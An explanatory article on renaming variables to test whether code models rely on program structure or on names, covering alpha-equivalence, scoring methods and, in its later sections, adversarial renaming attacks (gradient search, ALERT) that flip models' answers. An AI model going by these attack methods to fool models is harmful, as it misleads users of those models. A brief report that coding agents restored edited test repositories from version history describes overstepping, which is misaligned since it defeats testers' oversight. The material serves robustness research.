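# Renaming Variables to Test Whether a Model Has Learned Structure or Surface Names

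## Why should renaming a variable change nothing?

A renaming test is a way to find out what a machine-learning model relies on when it reads a program, a formula or a logic puzzle. The tester changes the variable names, keeps everything else fixed, and asks the model the same question again. The new names don't change the meaning of the text, so a model that works from its structure should give the same answer. A different answer suggests that the names influenced it. Researchers have run most of these tests on source code, first with small single-task neural networks and later with large language models, the general-purpose text predictors behind chatbots and coding assistants.

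Here is a short Python function, written twice.

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1 / len(var0)
```

Both versions return 7.0 for the list [4, 6, 11] because they add the same numbers in the same order and divide by the same length. The first version uses ordinary *identifiers*, the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and other objects, and a human reader can infer from them that the function deals with prices. The second version uses neutral placeholders instead. Both versions keep `len` because Python itself supplies that function under that name.

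### Bound names, and how a renaming goes wrong

In code like this, the names only connect the place that introduces a value with the places that use it. Python's *Execution model*, part of the official language reference, lists the constructs that introduce, or *bind*, a name, including function parameters, assignments, loop headers and imports. The *scope* of a name is the part of the program where it refers to a given binding. When more than one binding could apply, Python uses the one in the nearest enclosing scope. A name that a block uses but does not bind is *free* in that block, and its value has to come from outside the block. In the first function above, `prices`, `total` and `price` are bound and `len` is free.

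*Consistent renaming* replaces a bound name, and every reference to it, with one new name that clashes with no other. Logicians call this alpha-renaming or alpha-conversion, a term from the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, give the example of λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1, which are both the function that adds one to its input. Two texts that differ only by consistent renaming of their bound names are *alpha-equivalent*. Bound names behave the same way outside programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares λ with the "for all" and "there exists" of logic, which also bind variables, and a sum over i keeps its value when the index is renamed k.

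The new name must not clash with any other, but this condition is easy to break. The second line below is the first with `x` carelessly renamed to `rate`.

```python
def scale(x): return rate * x
def scale(rate): return rate * rate
```

If the rest of the program sets `rate` to 3, `scale(5)` returns 15 in the first version and 25 in the second. The results differ because `rate` was free in the first version and took its value from outside the function, whereas in the second the parameter has *captured* it. OpenDSA's *Alpha-Conversion*, a chapter of an online textbook from Virginia Tech, gives a smaller example. The function λx.y returns y whatever its input, but renaming x to y turns it into λy.y, which returns its input. The textbook's remedy is to pick a new name that does not occur anywhere in the body of the function.

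In *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)*, Erdweg, van der Storm and Dai (2014) turn this into a definition that software can check. They label the occurrences of names in a program and draw an arrow from each reference to its declaration. Two programs are alpha-equivalent if they have the same arrows and the same syntax apart from the names. In `scale`, the bad renaming redirected the arrow from `rate`, which had pointed outside the function, to the parameter.

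They also examined nine toolkits for building small special-purpose languages, each of which translated a questionnaire into Java or web code. Eight produced incorrect code for some choices of question name, such as `container`. The output of conventional tools, like that of learned models, can therefore depend on names that should not matter, though everyone agrees that this is a bug in a compiler.

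Bound variables do not even need names. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn devised a notation that replaces each bound variable with a number, found by counting the λs outwards from the variable to the one that binds it. The term λx.λy.x becomes λ λ 2, and every term alpha-equivalent to it becomes the same string.

In some programs, a variable's name does affect behaviour. Python's `eval`, for example, runs text as code. If a tool renames the variable `total` but leaves `eval("total")` unchanged, Python can't find the name and stops with an error. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) at Nanjing University exclude such cases from their renaming test for language models. In their standard test, they also keep the names of anything a snippet uses but does not define, and they check that the syntax tree is unchanged except for the renamed identifiers.

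### The requirement as an equation

Write x for the input text, f for the model and r for a consistent renaming. If the answer contains no names from the input, the model should satisfy

f(r(x)) = f(x) for every r.

This property is *invariance*. For example, a model should give the same answer when asked what `average_price` returns for [4, 6, 11], since the answer is 7.0 under any names. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, set the same requirement for neural networks that read Java methods. They call it a metamorphic relation, meaning one that should hold between a system's outputs on two related inputs. Such a relation is practical because testers can check it without knowing the right answer. If a question has only one right answer and the model gives different answers to alpha-equivalent inputs, at least one of them is wrong. Passing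 proves much less, because a model that replied 7.0 to every question would also be invariant.

Many answers do repeat names from the input. The requirement is then

f(r(x)) = r(f(x)) for every r,

which is *equivariance*. Renaming the input and then asking should give the same result as asking first and then renaming the answer. One of the tasks that Işık and Li study is of this kind: given a formula of propositional logic, find truth values that make it true. For "a and not b" the answer is a = true, b = false. Swap the two letters throughout and the formula becomes "b and not a", so the answer should become b = true, a = false. Invariance is the special case in which the answer has no names for r to change. The two terms come from the mathematics of symmetry and apply well beyond text. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) defines them for any group of changes to an input, and mentions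 networks for chemistry that exploit the fact that a molecule stays the same molecule when it turns in space.

For the renaming itself, Işık and Li use a one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary onto itself, which shuffles the interchangeable symbols and leaves every other token alone. Since the mapping is one-to-one, two different names can never become the same name, and this rules out the accident in `scale`. (Their theorem carries the label "invariance", though the equation in it is the one for equivariance.)

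When a question has several right answers, equivariance requires more than correctness. For example, setting a to true satisfies "a or b". Swapping the letters gives "b or a", and a model that again answers a = true is still correct. But it is not equivariant, because it chose the same letter both times rather than the same position. Whether that should count against the model depends on what the tester wants to know.

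### Why names invite shortcuts

Ordinary training enforces neither equation, because it adjusts a model to predict its examples well by any rule that works. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging test conditions. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when location no longer matches shape, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

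All of these rules pass any test on data from the same source as the training set, so separating them takes an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Renamed code is such an input. Geirhos and colleagues concede that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, and nobody can write down the full rule for recognising a cow or for understanding a program. But code has an advantage over pictures, because the invariance equation gives one condition that the full rule for programs must satisfy.

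Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is regularities in the data. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cows correctly but miss a cow on the beach. The second is training that only requires the network to tell categories apart. The network can use any feature that separates them and ignore the rest of the object without making more errors in training. They do not expect larger datasets alone to remove the problem, since many of these regularities come from real relationships in the world and also appear in large collections.

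Programmers pick names in code to describe what the code does, so a function with `sort` in its name generally sorts. A *name shortcut* is a learned rule that predicts the answer from the words in names and fails when those words stop matching the code's structure.

How tempting such a rule is depends on how regular human-written code is, and it turns out to be very regular. Hindle, Barr and colleagues, in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), proposed that the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", whatever a programming language would allow in theory. To test this they used n-gram models, which predict each token (a word or symbol) from the n − 1 tokens before it. They scored the models by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. For a text of m tokens it is

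H = −(1/m) Σ log₂ p(token i | the tokens before it).

On English text, the figure fell from about 10 bits using only single-word frequencies to just under 8 bits using long contexts. On Java code, it fell below 2 bits in some cases. An uncertainty of 2 bits is equivalent to choosing among 4 equally likely tokens, and 8 bits to choosing among 256.

Java's much stricter grammar could have explained the whole gap with English. Hindle and colleagues therefore trained a three-token model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Surprise was always higher on the other projects than on held-out code from the project used for training. All ten projects share Java's grammar, so the extra regularity within a project must come from something else, and Hindle and colleagues point to each project's own vocabulary and local habits. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming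 Language Corpora* (2018) revisited the comparison with English and found Java more repetitive even after accounting for grammar and syntax.

The general idea is called the *naturalness hypothesis*. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) defines it as the claim that software is a form of human communication, that large bodies of code have statistical properties similar to those of natural language, and that better programming tools can exploit these properties. The n-gram experiments measured how well one can guess the next token. Claiming that names also predict what code *does* goes slightly further. Shen and colleagues argue that the words in identifiers may help a model because they correlate with behaviour in ordinary code.

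### Three meanings of "spurious"

"Spurious" can mean at least three things when applied to the influence of variable names on a model, and each requires a different response.

When the task is to predict a program's output, variable and function names are irrelevant by definition. What `average_price` returns for a given list depends only on its operations and the list, so the invariance equation always holds for the correct answer. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) describe code as communicating through two channels, its structure and its human naming, and hold that predicting a program's output should need only the structure. A model whose prediction changes when the names change is doing something wrong on this task, even if it is often right.

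If a model is asked instead what the function is *for*, the names become evidence. The loop shows that the function computes an average, but only the names show that it averages prices, and a good summary would mention that. Shen and colleagues therefore call such information "useful rather than spurious by default". But names can be unreliable, because a colleague may rewrite the function to return the median and leave the old name in place, or someone may choose a misleading name on purpose. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading "beacons", recognisable cues in code, led human programmers to a false first interpretation too. It would be unreasonable to ask a model to ignore names on such a task, but one can ask it to notice when the name and the code conflict, and to go with the code.

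The remaining possibility is that the name works as a key to a memorised item. Suppose the training data contained the exact text of `average_price`, along with a worked example and its result. A model might then recognise the function and produce 7.0 without following the loop. Le and colleagues suspect something similar when they describe identifiers as "retrieval cues for memorized patterns". Such a key need not describe what the function does. If the original programmer had called the function `zebra`, then `zebra` would be the key, and replacing it with a neutral placeholder could disrupt recall as much as replacing it with a misleading name.

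A name can be irrelevant to the question, informative in ordinary code, and familiar to a particular model from its training, all at once. For example, a model asked for the output of a well-known benchmark function may use an irrelevant name, partly because similar names were informative in training and partly because it has seen that function before. Hiding the names would remove nothing the model needs to answer the question. If the task were to summarise the function, hiding them would also remove real evidence of what the function does.

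## How is a renaming test built and scored?

A renaming tool first parses the program into a *syntax tree*, a structured record of its definitions, operations and references. A simple search-and-replace for `price` would also change part of `average_price`, and perhaps a quoted column heading that the program needs to find its data. In the tree, the variable `price` and the quoted text `"price"` are different kinds of item. The tool can then list the names that may change, draw a new name for each, replace every reference, and check that nothing else has changed.

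### Which names may change

Testers draw up this list in very different ways. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, use a strict renamer. They test coding agents, language models that search, edit and run code over many steps, and alter whole repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. One altered repository can contain thousands of rewrites, so a rule that is unsafe only in rare cases will probably be applied to one of those cases. Their renamer renames only variables created by a plain assignment inside a function, and it skips any that the function passes as an argument or assigns more than once.

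These rules would leave `average_price` unchanged because its four names are a function name, a parameter (`prices`), a loop variable (`price`) and a variable that the function assigns twice (`total`). Shen and colleagues, who work with short snippets, replace names of all these kinds. The strict renamer is less likely to break a program, but it removes less of the information in the names. A small drop in a model's score with this renamer is therefore weaker evidence that the model ignores names.

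Much of the caution concerns names also used outside the function. Suppose `average_price` is in `shop.py`, and another file contains these lines.

```python
import shop
shop.average_price([4, 6, 11])
shop.average_price(prices=[4, 6, 11])
getattr(shop, "average_price")([4, 6, 11])
```

If a tool renames the function only in `shop.py`, all three calls fail. If it also updates references to the function in the other file, the first two calls work again, but the last still fails because it looks up the function by quoted text. If the tool renames only the parameter `prices`, the middle call fails because it uses that name to label the argument.

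A program can also assemble a name from parts. Django, a Python framework for websites, creates methods with names like `get_status_display` by inserting a field's name into the template `get_%s_display`. A tool that searched Django's own code for the full method name would find no definition to rename. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) work through a bug in this mechanism, and their renaming has to change the template itself to `render_%s_label`.

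Programs that inspect their own structure, which is called *reflection*, cause similar problems. Python's `locals()` returns the names of a function's variables along with their values, so renaming a variable changes what it returns. In Pydantic, a data validation library, a class's attribute names normally have to match the keys in the incoming data. Mahmud and colleagues skip a rewrite if they can't confirm from the code that it is safe.

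Names from external libraries also stay unchanged, because the tester doesn't control the code that defines them. Shen and colleagues partly worked around this by adding a line that assigns the external function to a new local name, such as `var3 = len`, and using the new name from then on. The added line could itself affect accuracy, so to avoid attributing its effect to the new names, they also tested code with a similar block of unused code and no renaming. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the unused code alone lowered accuracy at matching functions to descriptions from 78.3% to 64.0%. When both versions had neutral local names and an added block, replacing the external names as well lowered accuracy by only about another 2.5 points.

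### Replacing the names

Mahmud and colleagues' renamer looks for a synonym of the original name in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. If it finds no suitable synonym, or if the synonym is already used as a name in the same file, it uses five random letters instead. It then updates every reference, including those in nested functions, unless a nested function defines its own variable with the same name.

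When a test renames a whole repository, the new names also have to be consistent. Chen and colleagues split each name into words and replace each word the same way everywhere, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names that contain it. They also rename files and folders, and they keep capitals and underscores where they were.

A translator between the repository and the agent applies the new names without editing the repository. It converts what the agent reads into the new names and converts the agent's commands back before they run. When Mahmud and colleagues edited the files directly, some agents noticed the strange code, checked the project's version history and restored the original.

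Names may also need to be changed in text that accompanies the code. A bug report about `QuerySet` would be much harder to use if that name had become `LedgerSuite` in the repository, so the translator converts the report too. Shen and colleagues change a function's name in its description whenever the exact name appears there, which happened in only 2 of their 600 descriptions. They leave parameter names and other words unchanged because these may carry information needed for the task.

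### Checking that nothing else changed

Published tools don't always preserve behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications describing code rewrites that are meant to preserve behaviour, 25 of which include renaming variables. They took 39 transformations from four of these publications, applied them to C and C++ functions, and read up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did. The 39 include rewrites of loops and conditions, so this isn't a failure rate for renaming, but testers should check that a borrowed tool preserves behaviour before relying on it.

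The faulty renaming of `scale`, whose parameter captured the outside name `rate`, is a useful test of the checks. The faulty version still parses and compiles, and its syntax tree differs only in the names, because both versions multiply one name by another.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, run each renamed program on its original input and compare the outputs. This would usually catch the fault, but it would miss it if `rate` happened to equal the input, because both versions would then return the same number.

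Running a test suite checks many more inputs. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of rewrite, including renaming, at every eligible place in three Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total. Every test gave the same result as before. They don't regard this as proof that the rewrites preserve behaviour, because tests only cover the behaviour someone thought to test. For bug-fixing tasks, they also confirm that the tests that exposed the bug still fail, since a rewrite that accidentally fixed the bug would leave the agent with no bug to fix.

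Erdweg and colleagues draw arrows from references to declarations, which catches the fault in `scale` whatever the input. Shen and colleagues include a check for alpha-equivalence in one of their experiments. But the arrows only cover references that a parser can recognise, so they miss a name inside quoted text, and the tester has to run the program to find the damage. None of these checks shows whether a bug report still fits the code, so for each kind of change, Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 randomly chosen tasks with their originals.

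### The ladder of replacement names

What a drop means depends on the new names. The table lists the usual choices, with `average_price` and `total` as the names to replace.

| New names | Example | What the choice isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Close synonyms | `mean_cost`, `running_sum` | Whether the exact wording matters when the description survives |
| Neutral | `func0`, `var1` | The loss of the description |
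| Random | `qhzvt`, `mwkpe` | The loss of the description, plus the oddness of the strings |
| Misleading | `count_vowels`, `vowels` | The pull of a wrong description |
| Shuffled within the program | `total`, `average_price` | Whether the model ties each name to the right role, with the vocabulary unchanged |

Comparing neutral with misleading names is especially informative because neither kind describes the code correctly. If a model does worse with misleading names, the lack of a correct description can't be the whole reason.

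Some published tests use names that don't fit neatly into one type. Le and colleagues use names made of look-alike characters, so their test also checks whether a model can tell variables apart. Spiess and colleagues draw names from 50 popular Python projects, picking common names more often. These names are familiar but probably irrelevant, and some will mislead by accident. `LedgerSuite`, the new name in Chen and colleagues' test, is closer to misleading than to neutral because the word "ledger" has its own associations. A drop in that test could therefore come from losing the familiar name, following the new one, or both.

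Scores don't always fall as the new names move further from the original meaning. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to complete partly written functions, it solved 66.9% with the original names, 61.4% with close synonyms, 65.4% with neutral names and 55.5% with misleading ones. They suggest that synonyms may bring associations of their own, but they did not test this separately.

Shen and colleagues take their misleading names from a *donor*, another function chosen at random. They give the function the donor's name, the first variable the name of the donor's first variable, and so on. This lets them measure a *directional effect*, a shift of the answer towards what the misleading names suggest. In one version, the model chooses between the true description of the code and the donor's description. In another, the model writes a summary, and the tester measures how similar it is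 to the donor's description. Because unrelated descriptions also share some words, the researchers use the similarity to a random description as the baseline. A model that is merely confused by strange names should not score above this baseline.

### From answers to scores

Suppose a model predicts the output of 100 programs, once with the original names and once after renaming.

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
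|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The *renaming drop* is the score before renaming minus the score after, here 90% − 85% = 5 percentage points. The *relative drop* is the renaming drop divided by the original score, here 5/90, or 5.6%.

Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. When Shen and colleagues used misleading names in their completion task, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 86.2% to 57.5% and LLaMA3-70B from 62.2% to 40.9%. DeepSeek lost more points (28.7 against 21.3), but LLaMA3 lost a slightly larger share of its original score (34.2% against 33.3%). Readers also have to check the sign, because Spiess and colleagues subtract the original score from the renamed score and so report a loss as a negative number.

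Both figures leave out most of the changes in the example. After renaming, the model failed 10 programs it had previously got right and solved 5 it had previously got wrong, so 15 results changed for a net drop of 5. The *rate of changed answers* is between 15% and 20%, because the model may also have given a different wrong answer on any of the 5 programs it got wrong both times.

A renaming test that reports only the net result can hide large changes in both directions. Hort and colleagues found such changes in a test where most rewrites altered spacing, comments or unused code rather than names. They applied the 16 transformations that had passed their check to functions that two models label as vulnerable or safe. The labels changed in 49% of cases, with 25% going from vulnerable to safe and 24% from safe to vulnerable.

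When a model gets an answer right only after the code is changed, the change may have made the task easier, so the success isn't necessarily luck. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) gives an example in which a harmless rewrite stored a complicated condition in a variable. The repair model had failed to fix the bug in the original code, but could now fix it by negating that variable. Renaming could also help a model if the original names were poor.

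### Is the drop larger than chance?

If renaming had no systematic effect, a program whose result changed would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *McNemar's test* checks this. Write b for the number of newly wrong programs and c for the number of newly right ones. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and here it is (10 − 5)² / 15 = 25/15 = 1.67. The usual threshold is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time, so the example gives no good evidence that renaming hurt the model. An exact calculation agrees: 15 tosses of a fair coin split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. The 85 programs whose result stayed the same don't enter the formula, because they can't show which direction is more common. With 1,000 programs in the same proportions, the statistic would be 2,500/150 = 16.7, and chance would be a poor explanation for the same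 5-point drop.

Testing many models brings back the risk of false alarms. Spiess and colleagues compare 14 models on original, rewritten and renamed programs, which makes 28 comparisons. If nothing had any effect, one or two of these would still cross the significance threshold on average. They don't correct for this because they treat each model as a separate experiment, and they avoid drawing conclusions across models from these tests. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues apply Holm's correction within each model, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. They also allow for the possibility that test items from the same software project are not independent.

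### Average renaming and worst renaming

A program has a vast number of possible renamings, and a model may handle some better than others. A test can draw renamings at random and average the results, or search for the renaming that lowers the model's performance the most.

Suppose a program has 1,000 possible renamings and the model fails on 10 of them. Its average score on that program is 99%, but its worst-case score is zero. Ten random draws would miss all the failures about 90% of the time. The average is the better guide to ordinary variation in naming style, while the worst case matters if someone may choose names to fool the model. Mahmud and colleagues sample renamings at random, so their results may understate the damage an adversary could do by searching for the worst ones. Such searches have flipped models' answers by changing a single name.

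The share of programs that a model answers correctly under *every* sampled variant is stricter than the average, though it still isn't a true worst case. Spiess and colleagues define a score of this kind for changed inputs rather than changed names. They gave each program ten new inputs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted 79.6% of the outputs correctly. But it got all ten right for only 56.1% of the programs. For renaming, the corresponding score is

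(1/P) Σ over programs p of Π over renamings r of 1[the answer to r(p) is right],

where P is the number of programs and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single failure makes the whole product zero.

The share of programs answered correctly under every renaming depends on how errors are distributed across programs, which average accuracy doesn't show. With ten renamings per program and an average accuracy of 95%, this share could be anywhere from 50%, if each error falls on a different program, to 95%, if the errors are concentrated on as few programs as possible. Adding renamings can only lower the share or leave it unchanged, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number of renamings.

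### Why agents need repeated runs

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, with no change to the code. Suppose an agent solves every task 80% of the time, whatever the variable names. If a tester runs it once on the original and once on the renamed version of each task, the two results will still differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of tasks on average.

Repeating only the renamed runs can still produce a false drop in the score. Suppose an agent solves each task 80% of the time, whatever the variables are called. If the tester keeps only the tasks the agent solved in a first run and counts that run as 100%, the score over many renamed runs will fall to 80%. That drop comes entirely from how the tester picked the tasks. Mahmud and colleagues also chose tasks that one of their models had already solved, but they then ran every agent 20 more times on each original task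 and compared these runs with one run on each of 20 variants.

One run per variant may look too few, but it makes the best use of a fixed budget if the aim is to estimate the average. Mahmud and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated success rate is

σ²/N + ν/R,

where N is the number of variants, R is the total number of runs, σ² is how much the chance of success differs between variants, and ν is the average randomness of a run on a single variant. Repeating a variant uses up runs without increasing N.

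For example, let σ² = 0.04, ν = 0.12 and R = 20. Twenty variants with one run each give a variance of 0.008, or a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Four variants with five runs each give 0.016, or about 13 points. With only one run per variant, however, we can't tell whether a failure occurred because the variant was hard or because the agent was unlucky.

Even with 20 runs on each side, only a difference of roughly 25 points on a single task would stand out from the noise. Mahmud and colleagues therefore rely on averages over 26 or 28 tasks. The exact error bound they derive for these averages has a margin of 7 to 8 points, wider than the largest average drop they found (6.7 points). Their significant results instead come from approximate intervals, which they acknowledge may be somewhat too narrow.

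## How easily can one changed name flip a model's answer?

Much of the early research tested networks that guess the name of a method (a function that belongs to a class) from its body. Training data is plentiful because Java programs consist largely of methods, and each one already has a name that the researcher can hide. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained one such network, *code2vec*, on about 14 million Java methods, and it became a common target for renaming tests.

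### How code2vec reads a method

code2vec starts from the syntax tree, which has names and constants at its leaves. It takes pairs of leaves and records the path through the tree that connects them, together with the words at the two ends. In `total = 0`, for example, one path runs from `total` up to the assignment and down to `0`. The network turns the path and each of the two words into a list of numbers, and joins the three lists. It then gives every path a learned weight, called *attention*, and averages all the paths in the method into a single list of numbers. From that average it computes a probability for each method name it knows.

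The code2vec model worked well on some hard cases. It predicted the name `reverseArray` with 77% probability for a method that copies an array backwards. It also correctly named three methods with nearly the same loop: `contains`, `get` and `indexOf`.

Renaming a variable changes the word at the end of each path that touches it, but not the path itself. A variable that appears five times can affect dozens of paths. The network learns separate numbers for each word, and nothing in its design makes two words interchangeable when they fill the same position.

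### Renaming one variable at a time

In an example from Rabin and colleagues, a Java method compares two identifiers and has a parameter called `other`. code2vec correctly predicted the method's name, `compareTo`, but predicted `getCount` after they renamed the parameter to `var0`. The word `compareTo` was still in the body, because the method calls another method of that name. The name `var0` also appeared in the training data, so it was not new to the model.

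To find out how common this was, they trained three kinds of network on three collections of Java code, the smallest from 11 projects and the largest from 9,500. The networks were code2vec; code2seq, which processes each path node by node; and GGNN, which works on a graph of the program with extra links for data and control flow. For each variable in a test method, they made a copy of the method with only that variable renamed, which produced about 1.8 million copies. The table gives the share of copies for which the prediction changed.

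| Network | Smallest collection | Largest collection | All three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 54.9% | 42.1% | 44.9% |
| code2seq | 57.2% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| GGNN | 28.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

These rates overstate how often renaming made a correct prediction wrong, because most of the original predictions were already wrong. Across the study's six kinds of rewrite, code2vec changed 10% to 43% of its correct predictions and 38% to 76% of its incorrect ones, depending on the rewrite and the collection. GGNN changed 2% to 9% of its correct predictions and 31% to 62% of its incorrect ones. A network with low confidence in its answer switches easily from one wrong guess to another.

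code2vec was also sensitive to changes that had nothing to do with existing names. Adding one unused variable changed 34% of its predictions, and swapping two independent statements changed 65%. So the example of `compareTo` and `getCount` does show that a name mattered, but the overall rate partly reflects a network that was unstable in general.

GGNN differed from the other two when more variables changed at once. Among the largest collection's methods with at least four variables, renaming three quarters of the variables instead of one quarter raised code2vec's rate of changed predictions from 46% to 57%, but GGNN's only from 33% to 35%. One likely reason is that GGNN's input includes data-flow links, which renaming does not affect.

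### Searching for the worst name

Rabin and colleagues used placeholder names without checking which ones would disrupt the model's predictions most. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, searched for a name that would make the network give a wrong answer of their choice. In training, an algorithm computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network is from the desired answer, and then the *gradient*, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Yefet and colleagues use the same technique but keep the weights fixed and adjust the variable's name.

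To turn the name into numbers, they write it as a list with one entry for each word in the network's vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. This list is v, the program is c, the weights are θ, and the wrong answer they want from the network is y_bad. The search then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the loss J(θ, c, y_bad), treating the wrong answer as if it were the right one.
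2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to v, and take a step of size η against it: v′ = v − η ∇J.
3. The result is no longer a list of zeros and a single 1, so pick the word with the largest entry.
4. Rename the variable to that word throughout the program and run the network. Stop if it gives the wrong answer, and otherwise start again from the new name.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, `array`, `list`, `ttypes` and `count`, and the variable is called `array`, so v = (1, 0, 0, 0). If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1, −1.5, 0.4) and η is 1, then v′ = (0.8, 0.1, 1.5, −0.4). The third entry is the largest, so the search tries `ttypes`. The gradient only estimates the effect of a renaming, because it describes a small step and a renaming jumps from one word to another. The search therefore has to test each candidate on the network and may need several rounds. To make the network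 give *any* wrong answer, the search moves in the direction that raises the loss for the correct answer.

In one example, code2vec labelled a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.5%. Renaming the method's parameter from `array` to `ttypes` changed the label to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. The label became `get` when the parameter was named `mstyleids`, and `indexOf` when it was named `possiblematches`.

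Each attack renamed only one variable. For 94% of the methods that code2vec had labelled correctly, the search found a name that led to some wrong label. Forcing a *particular* wrong label was much harder. The paper's headline rate of 89% is for `mergeFrom`, the easiest of ten target labels. The rate for `clear` was 17%, and the average over all ten was about 39%.

Trying random names from the training vocabulary, with as many attempts as the gradient search, still produced a wrong label for 66% of methods. Another simple technique used only word counts from the training data. For each target label, it chose the variable names most overrepresented in methods with that label, and it beat the gradient search on four of the ten targets, including `mergeFrom`. This technique didn't use the network's weights, so its success is good evidence that code2vec had learned a name shortcut from those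 word frequencies.

The same search was less effective against two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, on a different task. The networks had to fill a gap in a C# program with the right variable, chosen from at most a handful of candidates. The search renamed a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer it was meant to produce. This changed 42% of GGNN's correct answers and 16% of GNN-FiLM's, while replacing letters at random changed fewer than 5% for either network. Yefet and colleagues suspect that GNN-FiLM makes more use of the program's structure. But the graph networks were also much smaller than code2vec and had far fewer answers to choose from, so the comparison doesn't show why they were harder to fool.

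### Restricting the search to natural names

No code reviewer would expect a list of numbers to be called `ttypes`. An attack that depends on such names might never get past a human reader, and it reveals little about names programmers would plausibly choose. An earlier search method, MHM, had the same weakness. In one C function, it replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a search called ALERT, which caused the same flip by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. ALERT hides a variable's name and has a language model for code suggest replacements. It keeps the 30 suggestions that this language model represents most similarly to the original name. It then ranks the variables by how much the attacked model's confidence in the correct answer falls when an "unknown" symbol replaces each name. Starting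 with the top-ranked variable, it tries every suggestion, keeps the one that lowers that confidence most, and moves on to the next variable until the answer changes. If this fails, a genetic algorithm mixes and mutates whole sets of renamings. ALERT needs only the attacked model's answers and confidence, whereas the gradient search needs the weights of that model or a similar one.

Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked and how well they kept the original meaning. ALERT's names scored close to 4 out of 5 on average, and MHM's about 2. The table shows how often ALERT changed a correct answer from CodeBERT, a network pre-trained on code and its descriptions, or from GraphCodeBERT, which was also pre-trained on data flow.

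| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Is this function vulnerable to attack? | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| Do these two functions do the same thing? | 27.8% | 8.0% |
| Which programmer wrote this file? | 35.8% | 61.5% |

Flipped answers are the clearest evidence of a fault on the task that asks whether two functions do the same thing. The correct answer can't depend on variable names, and both models gave it about 97% of the time. Flips were also rarest on this task, especially for the model that had learned from data flow. The first task gives weaker evidence because both models were right only about 64% of the time before any attack, on a question with two possible answers, so many of their correct answers may have been close calls. On the third, names are legitimate evidence because programmers have naming habits, so a model that changes its answer when the names change may be behaving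 sensibly.

Success rates also vary between studies. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) measured an average success rate of 20% for ALERT across three tasks, about half of what Yang and colleagues found.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, compared seven search methods and three sources of new names under the same conditions, testing CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks. Renaming variables to random strings, without any search, changed 26% of correct answers on average. With natural names like ALERT's, the search methods changed between 38% and 49%. A genetic algorithm did best, but a simple greedy search came within about four percentage points of it with roughly a sixth of the queries to the model.

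Using natural names made the attack only slightly less successful. The genetic algorithm succeeded 53% of the time with random strings and 49% with ALERT's kind of names. Three developers flagged nearly all the random strings as unnatural, but fewer than 10% of ALERT's kind. When Wen and colleagues instead chose names that kept the model's representation of the whole program similar, the success rate rose to 54%, though the developers flagged between 21% and 35% of those names. Their best combination of two searches, using these names, succeeded 61% of the time, against 48% for ALERT's original method. Deciding whether two functions do the same thing was again the hardest task to attack, and even the best combinations changed only about a fifth of the answers.

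They also tried some of the successful renamings on GPT-3.5, and report that up to 49% of them worked. This is weak evidence about large language models, because each figure comes from ten samples. Their example prompt also shows the original and renamed functions side by side and asks whether the same person wrote both, and a changed name is a fair reason to answer no.

### When two built-in functions exchange names

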